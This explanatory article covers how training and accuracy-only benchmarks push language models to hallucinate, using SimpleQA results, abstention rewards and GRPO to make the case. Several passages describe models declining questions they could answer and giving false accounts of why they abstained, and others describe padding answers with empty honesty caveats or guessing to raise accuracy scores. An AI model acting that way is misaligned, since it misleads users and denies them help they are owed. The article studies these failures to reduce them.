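# Training language models against hallucination: guessing, hedging and the cost of extra words

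## How language models are trained and graded, and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They answer most ordinary questions well but occasionally produce an answer that is fluent, specific and false. Researchers call this a hallucination, or a fabrication. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it did not know.

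Developers try to train models not to hallucinate, largely by changing which answers score well. The scoring method affects what a model writes instead of making something up.

### From predicting text to answering questions

Training starts with pretraining. The developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is the unit in which models write and companies bill, about three quarters of an English word. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

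$$p(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_n) = p(w_1) \times p(w_2 \mid w_1) \times \ldots \times p(w_n \mid w_1 \ldots w_{n-1})$$

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it assigns a higher probability to text people wrote. As OpenAI noted in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), this text has no labels marking sentences as true or false, and the model learns only from examples of fluent writing. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but it can't predict a stranger's birthday from patterns.

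The product of this stage, a base model, continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the base model Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Given the same words, Tülu 3 405B, a model that had gone through the later stages of training, named Bush, added the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models had the fact but delivered it differently, and even the shorter reply included a sentence that the prompt didn't call for.

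Those later stages are called post-training. It usually begins with imitation. Developers show the model good answers to many questions, and the model learns to predict them token by token, as in pretraining. Then comes reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a grader gives each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the higher-scoring responses more probable. This cycle repeats many times.

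Imitation corrects the model one token at a time towards a given text. Lambert explains that reinforcement learning from human preferences works on the whole response and also teaches the model what to avoid. When the whole response gets a single score, a caveat before a high-scoring answer becomes more probable along with the answer, whether or not the caveat helped. Averaging over many samples should remove most of this effect, unless the grader favors the caveat.

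### People, fixed rules and reward models

For open-ended writing the obvious grader is a person, who reads two replies and picks the better one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.8 lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives to crowd workers. But people are far too slow to judge every response that reinforcement learning generates, so developers use their choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which reply people would prefer. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores it gives to two replies, the standard formula for the chance that people choose A is

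$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Training raises this probability for the replies that people chose, and the reward model can then score new text without the workers. The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so truth affects the scores only as far as the workers noticed it and cared about it. If they could not tell a correct date from an invented one, the reward model cannot learn the difference from their choices.

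A program can grade mathematics and programming tasks by a fixed rule, either comparing the final answer with a known solution or running the code against a set of tests. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed training runs, Verma (2026) writes that imitation teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and program-checked rewards teach judgement. A program's grade doesn't depend on taste, but the program may be written to count the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

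Factual questions fall somewhere between these cases. They have an answer key, but another language model often has to judge whether a reply such as "probably 1923" matches it. For longer answers with no single key, developers also use rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a setup in which a language model checks the reply against each criterion in an explicit list, and a formula combines the verdicts into one number. Any mistakes the judge makes carry over into the reward.

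### Errors about the world and errors about the situation

Hallucination here means a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact, a definition based largely on OpenAI's wording. Other researchers define it differently. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word back to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. In work on summaries, even a true statement could count if the source document did not support it. In the paper's example, a model has just read that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When someone asks where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination, while one who studies general knowledge might not. So a claim to have cut hallucinations by 40 per cent means little unless the reader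 knows what the testers checked the answers against.

Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. Factual hallucinations are errors about the world, such as a wrong date or an invented citation. Situational hallucinations are errors about the model's own circumstances. For example, a user asks for a summary of a contract but forgets to attach it, and the model writes a summary anyway. Anthropic tests for situational hallucinations with 500 prompts that call for tools the model does not have and 500 that refer to missing material. It counts a response as honest if it points out that the tool or material is missing.

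Inventing the contents of a missing attachment and guessing an obscure date probably call for different training. A model can detect from its input that an attachment is missing, and it loses no correct answer by saying so. For an obscure date, it has only its own uncertain recall, and declining to answer gives up any chance of being right. Most of the trade-offs between guessing, hedging and silence therefore concern facts about the world.

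### Four replies to one question

The following example is invented, including the town. Someone asks a model, with no web search to hand, in what year the public library in Marrowby opened. The correct answer is 1911. The model has a weak association with 1923. It might reply in any of these ways:

| Name | Reply |
|---|---|
| Bare guess | "It opened in 1923." |
| Abstention | "I don't know." |
| Hedged guess | "Probably 1923." |
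| Wrapped guess | "Honest caveat first: I want to be upfront that I can't verify this, and I'd rather be transparent about my limits than overstate my confidence. With that said, it opened in 1923. I may be wrong, and I have tried to be careful here, so please check a local source." |

The bare guess gives the reader a false date and no reason to doubt it. The abstention gives no date, but it takes a second to read and points the reader to a better source. The hedged guess gives a wrong date with a warning, which is a reasonable lead to check if the model is usually right when it says "probably". The wrapped guess gives the same date, much the same warning and one sensible piece of advice, but it is about sixty tokens longer and the reader has to find the year in the middle.

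An abstention is a reply that declines to answer because the model does not know, not because the request is dangerous. In practice, the line between abstaining and answering is unclear. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions that have no answer, uses a language model as its judge. The judge's instructions count expressions of high uncertainty as abstaining, along with a plain "I don't know", but not an answer without sufficient caveats. The wrapped guess could therefore well pass as an abstention, even though it contains the same wrong year as the bare guess.

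*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) records separately whether a reply abstains and whether it attempts an answer. This revealed a difference between models that a single abstention rate would have hidden. When the researchers steered five models towards abstaining, four of them mostly declined outright. The fifth, Qwen 3.5, abstained in 88 per cent of its replies, but in 60 per cent it both abstained and attempted an answer.

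Models sometimes answer "I don't know" to questions they would have answered correctly, which is called over-abstention. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested this by taking questions on which models had chosen the option "Unknown", removing that option and asking again. The models were right about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. If a model either has the answer or guesses at random, the models had the answer to roughly a third of the questions they had declined. When asked why they had abstained, they described the question as unanswerable in at least 94.6 per cent of cases.

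A hedge is wording that lowers the stated certainty of a claim. Linguists have studied hedges since George Lakoff's work of 1973, and *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) draws on a later linguist, Fraser, for the idea that hedges let speakers adjust their commitment to a statement. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a short list of hedges that includes "perhaps", "probably", "might" and "unclear", and contrasts them with boosters such as "clearly" and "definitely". Hedges are easy to count, but a count doesn't show whether a model hedges where it is more likely to be wrong. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time when it writes "probably" and 95 per cent of the time when it doesn't, the word helps readers judge how far to trust a claim. It would not help them if the model were right 80 per cent of the time in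 both cases.

An honesty marker is a phrase that announces candour, such as "honest caveat" or "to be honest". Removing those words from the wrapped guess changes neither its claims nor their level of certainty, so an honesty marker cannot carry information the way a hedge can. A tally of thousands of replies might show that "to be honest" tends to come before mistakes, but that would be a fact about the model's habits, not part of what the phrase means.

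Self-description is broader. It includes any text in which a model describes its own honesty, certainty, limits or procedure instead of addressing the subject of the question. Some of it is what the user needs, such as "I can't see an attachment", but readers can't check or use a remark like "I have tried to be careful here". The models that wrongly attributed their abstentions to the questions show that self-description is not reliable evidence of what a model can do.

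*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) draws a similar distinction between genuine markers of uncertainty, which tie a claim to some evidence, and "performed hesitancy", which sounds like doubt but lacks its substance. In a comparison of 75 essays by language models and 150 by people, performed hesitancy was twice as dense in the models' essays. However, the prompt told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and to "engage honestly with uncertainty", so part of the difference may come from the models following instructions.

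### Calibrated wording and cautious wording

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. In Kalai and colleagues' example of a weather forecaster, it should rain on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain, and the same should hold for every other figure the forecaster uses. A model can be well calibrated without knowing much. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in the language, while a model that knows some Māori has to work out how far its knowledge goes.

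Cautious wording isn't necessarily connected with any of this. A model that put "probably" in front of every statement, even that Paris is the capital of France, would sound modest, but its readers would soon learn to ignore the word.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested how closely a model's hedges match its confidence, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They had each model answer the same question several more times, and measured its confidence in a sentence as the share of those extra answers that did not contradict it. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing a given hedge, which gave one figure for "I think", another for "it is likely", and so on. On new questions from the same set, these figures differed from the measured confidence by 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from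 0 to 1. The error was larger on other sets, rising from 0.11 to 0.26 for GPT-5.

Different hedges also lay close together. Most models kept their hedges in a fairly steady order from one set to the next, but much of that steadiness came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for the model Qwen3-32B dropped from 0.88 to 0.27. So readers can probably learn something from whether a model hedges, but rather little from which hedge it chooses. Even this concerns only the model's consistency, and a model can answer 1923 every time and still be wrong.

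Vague hedges also make grading harder. Liu, Gangal and colleagues insist that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are separate claims. Testers can check "70 per cent likely" against the record, but not a bare "likely", which the framework leaves out. A model can therefore lower its measured rate of hallucination by changing "X is true" to "X is likely true", even if it has learned nothing new. Kalai and colleagues sort replies into correct, incorrect and abstaining, and concede that this leaves out wording such as "I would guess".

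Tests that count only correct answers favour a bare guess because it is sometimes right. A developer can discourage such guesses by penalising wrong answers, but the penalty doesn't specify what the model should do instead. The model might learn more and answer 1911. If it doesn't, it can avoid the penalty by abstaining, and may also avoid it by hedging or adding sixty tokens of caveats, depending on the grader. One hypothesis is that these penalties cause models to fill their replies with caveats and talk of honesty. Another is that graders simply prefer longer answers. When a reward punishes the bare guess, which of the other replies does training produce?

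## Why grading by accuracy teaches models to guess

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang give the fullest account of why accuracy tests favour the bare guess and how this affects language models. OpenAI, where three of them worked, released it as a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. They argue that pretraining leaves a model prone to making up facts, and that developers then choose between models using tests that reward this. The mathematics is much the same in both versions, but the team changed the title for *Nature*, renamed its main proposal from "confidence targets" to "open rubrics", credited older work on error penalties, dropped a pair of plots about GPT-4 and added an experiment on four recent models.

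### Errors from error-free text

Some hallucinations repeat false statements in the training text. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model would make errors even if every sentence it learned from were true. Their proof compares writing with sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the text the model is learning to imitate and half picked at random from all the plausible false ones. The task is to sort the valid from the false. Any language model can serve as a sorter: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and reject it otherwise. Then

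$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the chance that the model writes an error, err_iiv is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cutoff and their total probability in the text it imitates.

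The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the sorter can be wrong. The first is to accept a false statement. That statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the sorter's. The second is to reject a valid statement because the model gave it too little probability. A calibrated model still puts about the right total probability below the cutoff. Valid statements below the cutoff account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, since each gets no more than 1/|E|, and the rest falls on errors.

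A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny even if "I don't know" also counts as valid. If the birthday appears nowhere in the training text, sorting the true date from the false ones is close to chance. The sorting error can then approach one half, and the bound on written errors approaches 100 per cent.

Nobody can count the facts a model has never seen, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. The share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The errors need not fall on the facts seen once, which the model might remember perfectly well, because the share of those facts is only a way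 to estimate how many others it never saw.

The precise version, which holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent, is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where sr is the share of training examples that state a fact found only once, N is the number of examples, and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c. With a billion examples and 364 wrong dates, the two middle terms take about one percentage point off the 20. With a million examples, the term in N alone takes off about 12, so the rule of thumb needs a lot of data.

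The proof in the supplement to Kalai and colleagues relies on the fact that training can't depend on a date missing from the training text. The proof can therefore draw the date at random after training, and no sorter can beat chance on it. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and, for other questions, picks among the possible answers with equal probability. Its error rate comes close to the bound, so the bound can't be made much stronger.

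Facts seen only once in training do not account for all hallucinations. CVs and reference lists mention books and articles repeatedly, so few of these should count as facts seen once. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to poor models, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Letter counting is a clearer example of a poor model. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that DEEPSEEK has two or three Ds, although nothing about the word is rare or hidden. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

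The bound also applies only while δ is small. Pretraining keeps it small because training scales up the probabilities above the cutoff whenever doing so would improve the model's predictions. Later stages of training may not keep it small. OpenAI's preprint gives the example of a program that answers some questions from a stored list or with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, and although it would be badly calibrated in this technical sense, that wouldn't matter to users. So hallucination is close to unavoidable for a base model that imitates its training text well, but in principle a developer can train it away afterwards.

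The preprint reprints two plots from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 that compare the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options A to D on multiple-choice questions with how often those options were right. The two agreed well before reinforcement learning and less well after it, which confirms that later training can reduce calibration. The plots don't show whether this change helped, since a model becomes less calibrated both when it learns to hold back doubtful answers and when it becomes overconfident.

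### What a guess is worth

Developers could therefore use post-training to teach a model to abstain, but whether they want to depends partly on how they score its answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else, including an abstention, earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores higher than abstaining whenever p is above 0. Guessing a person's birthday at random, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average.

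Now subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a number between 0 and 1, and keep abstentions at zero. The average score of a guess becomes

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The model should answer when it is more than t likely to be right and should otherwise abstain. With t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points, and an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right has an average score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. (The preprint gives this penalty as 2, but its own formula yields 3.) The table shows the average scores of three guesses under the four penalties that Kalai and colleagues used.

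| Penalty for an error | Answer if more likely right than | 60% guess | 80% guess | 95% guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A tester can get the same behaviour without negative marks by giving 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. If t is 0.75, a model scores best on average by answering only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. No value of t suits every purpose, because a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry does more harm than a wrong expansion of an acronym.

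### The guesser at the top of the table

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as answering as many questions as possible while keeping wrong answers to a minimum, and the test counts unattempted questions separately. Developers still often quote only the percentage of correct answers. OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model slightly beat the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini on that measure, by 24 per cent to 22. But o4-mini got 75 per cent of the questions wrong and abstained on 1 per cent, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26 per cent wrong and abstained on 52 per cent.

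Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones gives net scores of −51 for o4-mini and −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score 0 and beat both. The ranking depends heavily on the penalty for wrong answers, and an accuracy table, which has no such penalty, puts o4-mini first even though it guesses more. This comparison isn't evidence that accuracy tables made o4-mini guess, because the two models differ in many other ways.

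For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues reran both models on SimpleQA, calling the newer one GPT-5-mini. They asked the questions first without scoring instructions, and then with a statement that only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model | Instructions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
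| GPT-5-mini | Only correct answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Only correct answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When both models were told that a blank would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini scored higher. It had looked less knowledgeable only because it had abstained more often. The table shows that its abstentions fell by about 62 percentage points, while its correct answers rose by about 6 and its wrong answers by about 56. If its other answers stayed the same, GPT-5-mini was right on fewer than one in ten of the questions it had previously declined, so over-abstention was a small problem here.

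SimpleQA's scoring would matter less if other tests rewarded caution. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". These include the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro; SWE-bench, in which a model's repair to a program either passes the tests or fails; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" might well score below a fabrication.

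The sample of ten is small, and the team chose it for influence, not coverage. One of the leaderboards belongs to HELM, a much larger collection of tests. Some of those tests do accept "I don't know", which is the correct answer to many questions in HELM's test of social bias. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error as well as accuracy, but that is a poor substitute for penalising wrong answers. A model could answer every question wrongly, state 0 per cent confidence each time and have perfect calibration.

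OpenAI concedes that tests don't directly cause hallucinations. The proposed explanation is that developers compare data, algorithms and finished models by their scores and keep whatever scores higher, so a change that reduces errors but also lowers accuracy looks like a step backwards. This is plausible, and the incentive is visible in how companies announce models, but neither version of the paper measures how much of the guessing this selection explains.

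### Stating the penalty in the question

The proposed remedy is to tell the model how the test will score it. An open-rubric question states the scoring rule in the prompt. For example, if a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the model should abstain when it is less than 50 per cent likely to be right. A closed rubric leaves the rule out. No single model can then do best under every penalty unless it is always right, because each penalty calls for a different amount of caution. With open rubrics, one model can do well under all of them by guessing when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high.

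Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to test whether each kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. They ran the test with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under the safeguard, the model answers the question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't. Each pair of figures in the table gives the score without the safeguard and then with it. The net score is the average per question, with 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

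| Model | Accuracy, closed | Accuracy, open | Net score, closed | Net score, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With a closed rubric, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models, though it removed many errors. Subtracting net score from accuracy shows that Gemini's wrong answers fell from 28 per cent to 9, and Grok's from 47 to 15. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. With open rubrics, the safeguard improved every score.

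The improvement in open accuracy came from giving the model a second attempt, and doesn't show that a model can abstain without losing accuracy. Abstaining has no benefit when wrong answers aren't penalized, so the team changed the safeguard to have the model pick the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed.

The models responded to the stated rule. Telling them about a penalty of 1 raised the net score of all four even without the safeguard, most of all for Grok 4, from 0.02 to 0.22. Kalai and colleagues also found that the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one. But they still abstained far too rarely. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so each would have done better by declining every question. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the models couldn't judge how likely they were to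 be right or didn't act on that judgment.

### Training on right answers only

Choosing models by benchmark score encourages guessing indirectly. Reinforcement learning on mathematics often uses the same scoring rule as the reward itself, which makes the rule's effect easier to observe. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) compared four small open models before and after such training, three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models were trained on about 40,000 competition problems, with a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but on these problems that reply always scored 0.

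The researchers then gave the models questions that have no answer. One set contained 600 word problems with something wrong or missing, and another contained 1,032 factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. After training, every model abstained less often on every set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had declined 30 per cent of the unanswerable word problems before training. Afterwards it declined 8 per cent, and the other three models declined 1 per cent or fewer.

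This comparison is much better evidence than the contrast between o4-mini and its successor because it follows the same models through training. The result is consistent with the scoring rule rewarding guesses, because a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0, so any chance of being right makes guessing score better on average. But every problem in the training set had an answer, so the models may instead have learned that problems always have one. The experiment can't separate this from learning that wrong guesses aren't penalized, and both probably contribute.

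To remedy this, Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's model o3-mini rewrite some of the training problems to make them unsolvable. It might delete a necessary figure, or replace "the set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015}" with "the set of some positive integers". On these problems, only "I don't know" earned the reward of 1. The researchers checked a sample of the rewritten problems by hand and found that about 87 per cent were sound. The next table shows the results when such problems made up 10 per cent of the training set. The first three columns of figures give the share of unanswerable questions declined after ordinary training and after the mixed training, and the last gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of answerable school mathematics problems.

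| Model | Word problems | Factual questions | Rewritten competition problems | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.90 → 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.80 → 0.80 |

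Three of the models learned to abstain and lost a few points of accuracy. The smallest model barely changed, and declined most unanswerable problems only when they made up 30 per cent of its training problems. Accuracy fell further on a set of 40 competition problems, by between 3 and 10 percentage points. The smallest model lost the most there even though it had hardly learned to abstain, so some of its loss is probably noise or the result of training on fewer solvable problems.

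The share of unanswerable problems affects whether a model earns more by answering or by declining. Suppose a model can't tell the two kinds of problem apart and solves a fraction a of the answerable ones. If 10 per cent are unanswerable, it earns 0.9a on average by always answering and 0.1 by always declining, so it should answer unless a is below about 11 per cent. If half are unanswerable, it earns 0.5a by answering and 0.5 by declining, so it does best by always declining, however many answerable problems it can solve. The models could tell the problems apart to some degree, so they did not end up declining everything. But at 50 per cent, average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.36 to 0.25 for Llama.

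Shi and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. They base this on training on mathematics carrying over to factual questions, but all five of their tests with answerable questions were mathematical. A model that declined 99 per cent of unanswerable factual questions may have learned to spot them, or it may have started declining factual questions in general. Testing it on ordinary factual questions would have shown which. Recognising a question that nobody could answer also differs from recognising one that this particular model doesn't know the answer to, because a missing figure is visible in the prompt, unlike a gap in the model's knowledge.

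### Objections

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input rather than risk a mistake, and the American SAT once took marks off for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Chow in the *Nature* version, and claim two additions: stating the penalty in the prompt and applying it to the tests that developers already care about. The second seems more important, because specialised hallucination tests have existed for years, and a developer whose model does well on one of them may still lose ground on the many others that grade by accuracy.

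Changing the scoring may not be enough. The four models in the *Nature* experiment were told the penalty and still answered too often, so developers would have to train models to abstain when the penalty warrants it, as well as test them on it. They could do this with ternary rewards, for instance. Chatbot users also rarely say how much an error would matter, which is why closed rubrics, as Kalai and colleagues concede, are closer to everyday use. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions penalties but still guess in ordinary conversations.

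Users may not want a careful model either. GPT-5-mini left 63 per cent of SimpleQA unanswered, and someone who got that many blanks from a chatbot might go to a competitor. Neither the *Nature* paper nor its preprint tested this. The closest they come is the WildBench marking scheme, which is a set of instructions to a language model, not a survey of users. OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a correct answer first, then no answer, then a wrong one, but a user can see a blank at once and may never discover an error. If so, users' ratings would favour guesses more than their interests do, and any bias towards confident answers in reward models would add to the pressure to guess.

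"Guess" may also be a better word than "hallucination" for much of what these tests measure. In the preprint's example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. The model had no settled answer and produced one anyway, which is nothing like a false perception. And when a prompt tells GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, it seems odd to call the resulting errors hallucinations, though they are counted the same way.

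Not every error is a guess, however. The safeguard that asks each question twice roughly separates unstable answers from stable ones, because the wrong answers that remain are mostly ones the model gave both times. For Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, about a third of wrong answers remained. For Claude Opus 4.5, about two thirds remained, with wrong answers falling from 30 per cent of all questions to 20 per cent. Some of those may be guesses the model tends to repeat, but others are presumably things it has learned wrongly. A penalty for errors can discourage a guess only if the model has some sign that it is guessing.

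The scoring formula also does not account for hedges or length. Adding sixty tokens of caveats does not lower the score, and how a hedge counts depends on the grader. Suppose a grader treats "Probably 1923, but please check" as correct if the year is right and as an abstention if it is wrong. With a 60 per cent chance of being right and a penalty of 3, the bare guess scores −0.6 on average, "I don't know" scores 0, and the hedged guess scores 0.6. Under that grader, a model would do best to hedge every answer it was unsure of, because a wrong hedged answer would incur no penalty.

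## Rewards that let a model decline to answer

Kalai and colleagues stated the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, and the models they tested still answered too often. Developers can instead build the penalty into reinforcement learning. The simplest way is a ternary reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the general error penalty set to 1, so an answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, which is better than abstaining only when p is above 50 per cent. If an abstention earns r instead of 0, the break-even point moves to (1 + r)/2. An abstention reward of 0.5 raises it to 75 per cent, and one of −0.5 lowers it to 25 per cent.

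That is the best policy for someone who knows p. Training uses only a sample of the model's answers and their scores, and whether the model ends up near this policy depends a good deal on the algorithm.

### Eight answers to one question

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, often eight, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

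$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_8)}$$

The result is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable.

Suppose a model gets a hard question right once, gets it wrong five times and abstains twice. The mean reward is (1 − 5)/8 = −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so each abstention has an advantage of about +0.71. On an easier question, the model is right six times, wrong once and abstains once. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.70, so the abstention has an advantage of −0.90.

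| Group of eight | Correct answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, 5 wrong, 2 abstentions | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 6 correct, 1 wrong, 1 abstention | +0.54 | −0.90 | −2.33 |

So training reinforces abstention on the first question and discourages it on the second, although its reward was 0 both times. The sign of the advantage depends only on whether wrong answers outnumber correct ones in the group. With a binary reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, the abstentions in the first group would get an advantage of −0.38, the same as the wrong answers.

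If all eight replies are abstentions, every reward and advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. If seven abstain and one is wrong, the wrong reply gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. A lone correct answer gets +2.65. So once a model rarely answers, every penalty has the same effect under GRPO as a penalty of 1, and the break-even point returns to 50 per cent. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derived this result in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. With a penalty of 4.5, a model should abstain unless it is 82 per cent sure, but if it rarely answers, GRPO would train it to answer when it is only 55 per cent sure.

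### Ternary against binary rewards

In *TruthRL* (2026, first appeared in 2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues ran the best-known test of the ternary reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The models answered either from memory or with retrieved documents in the prompt, and a larger Llama model checked the answers against a key. Every prompt allowed "I don't know". The table gives averages over the four sets, in per cent. Each cell lists the results for the original model, then the model trained with the binary reward, then the one trained with the ternary reward.

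| Setting | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, from memory | 32.1 / 36.7 / 31.0 | 53.1 / 63.3 / 20.5 | 14.8 / 0.0 / 48.5 |
| Qwen, from memory | 22.7 / 28.6 / 18.6 | 61.4 / 70.6 / 12.9 | 15.9 / 0.8 / 68.5 |
| Llama, with documents | 37.7 / 52.2 / 44.4 | 54.1 / 47.7 / 18.8 | 8.2 / 0.1 / 36.8 |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 / 47.9 / 37.6 | 46.5 / 50.1 / 14.6 | 14.9 / 2.0 / 47.8 |

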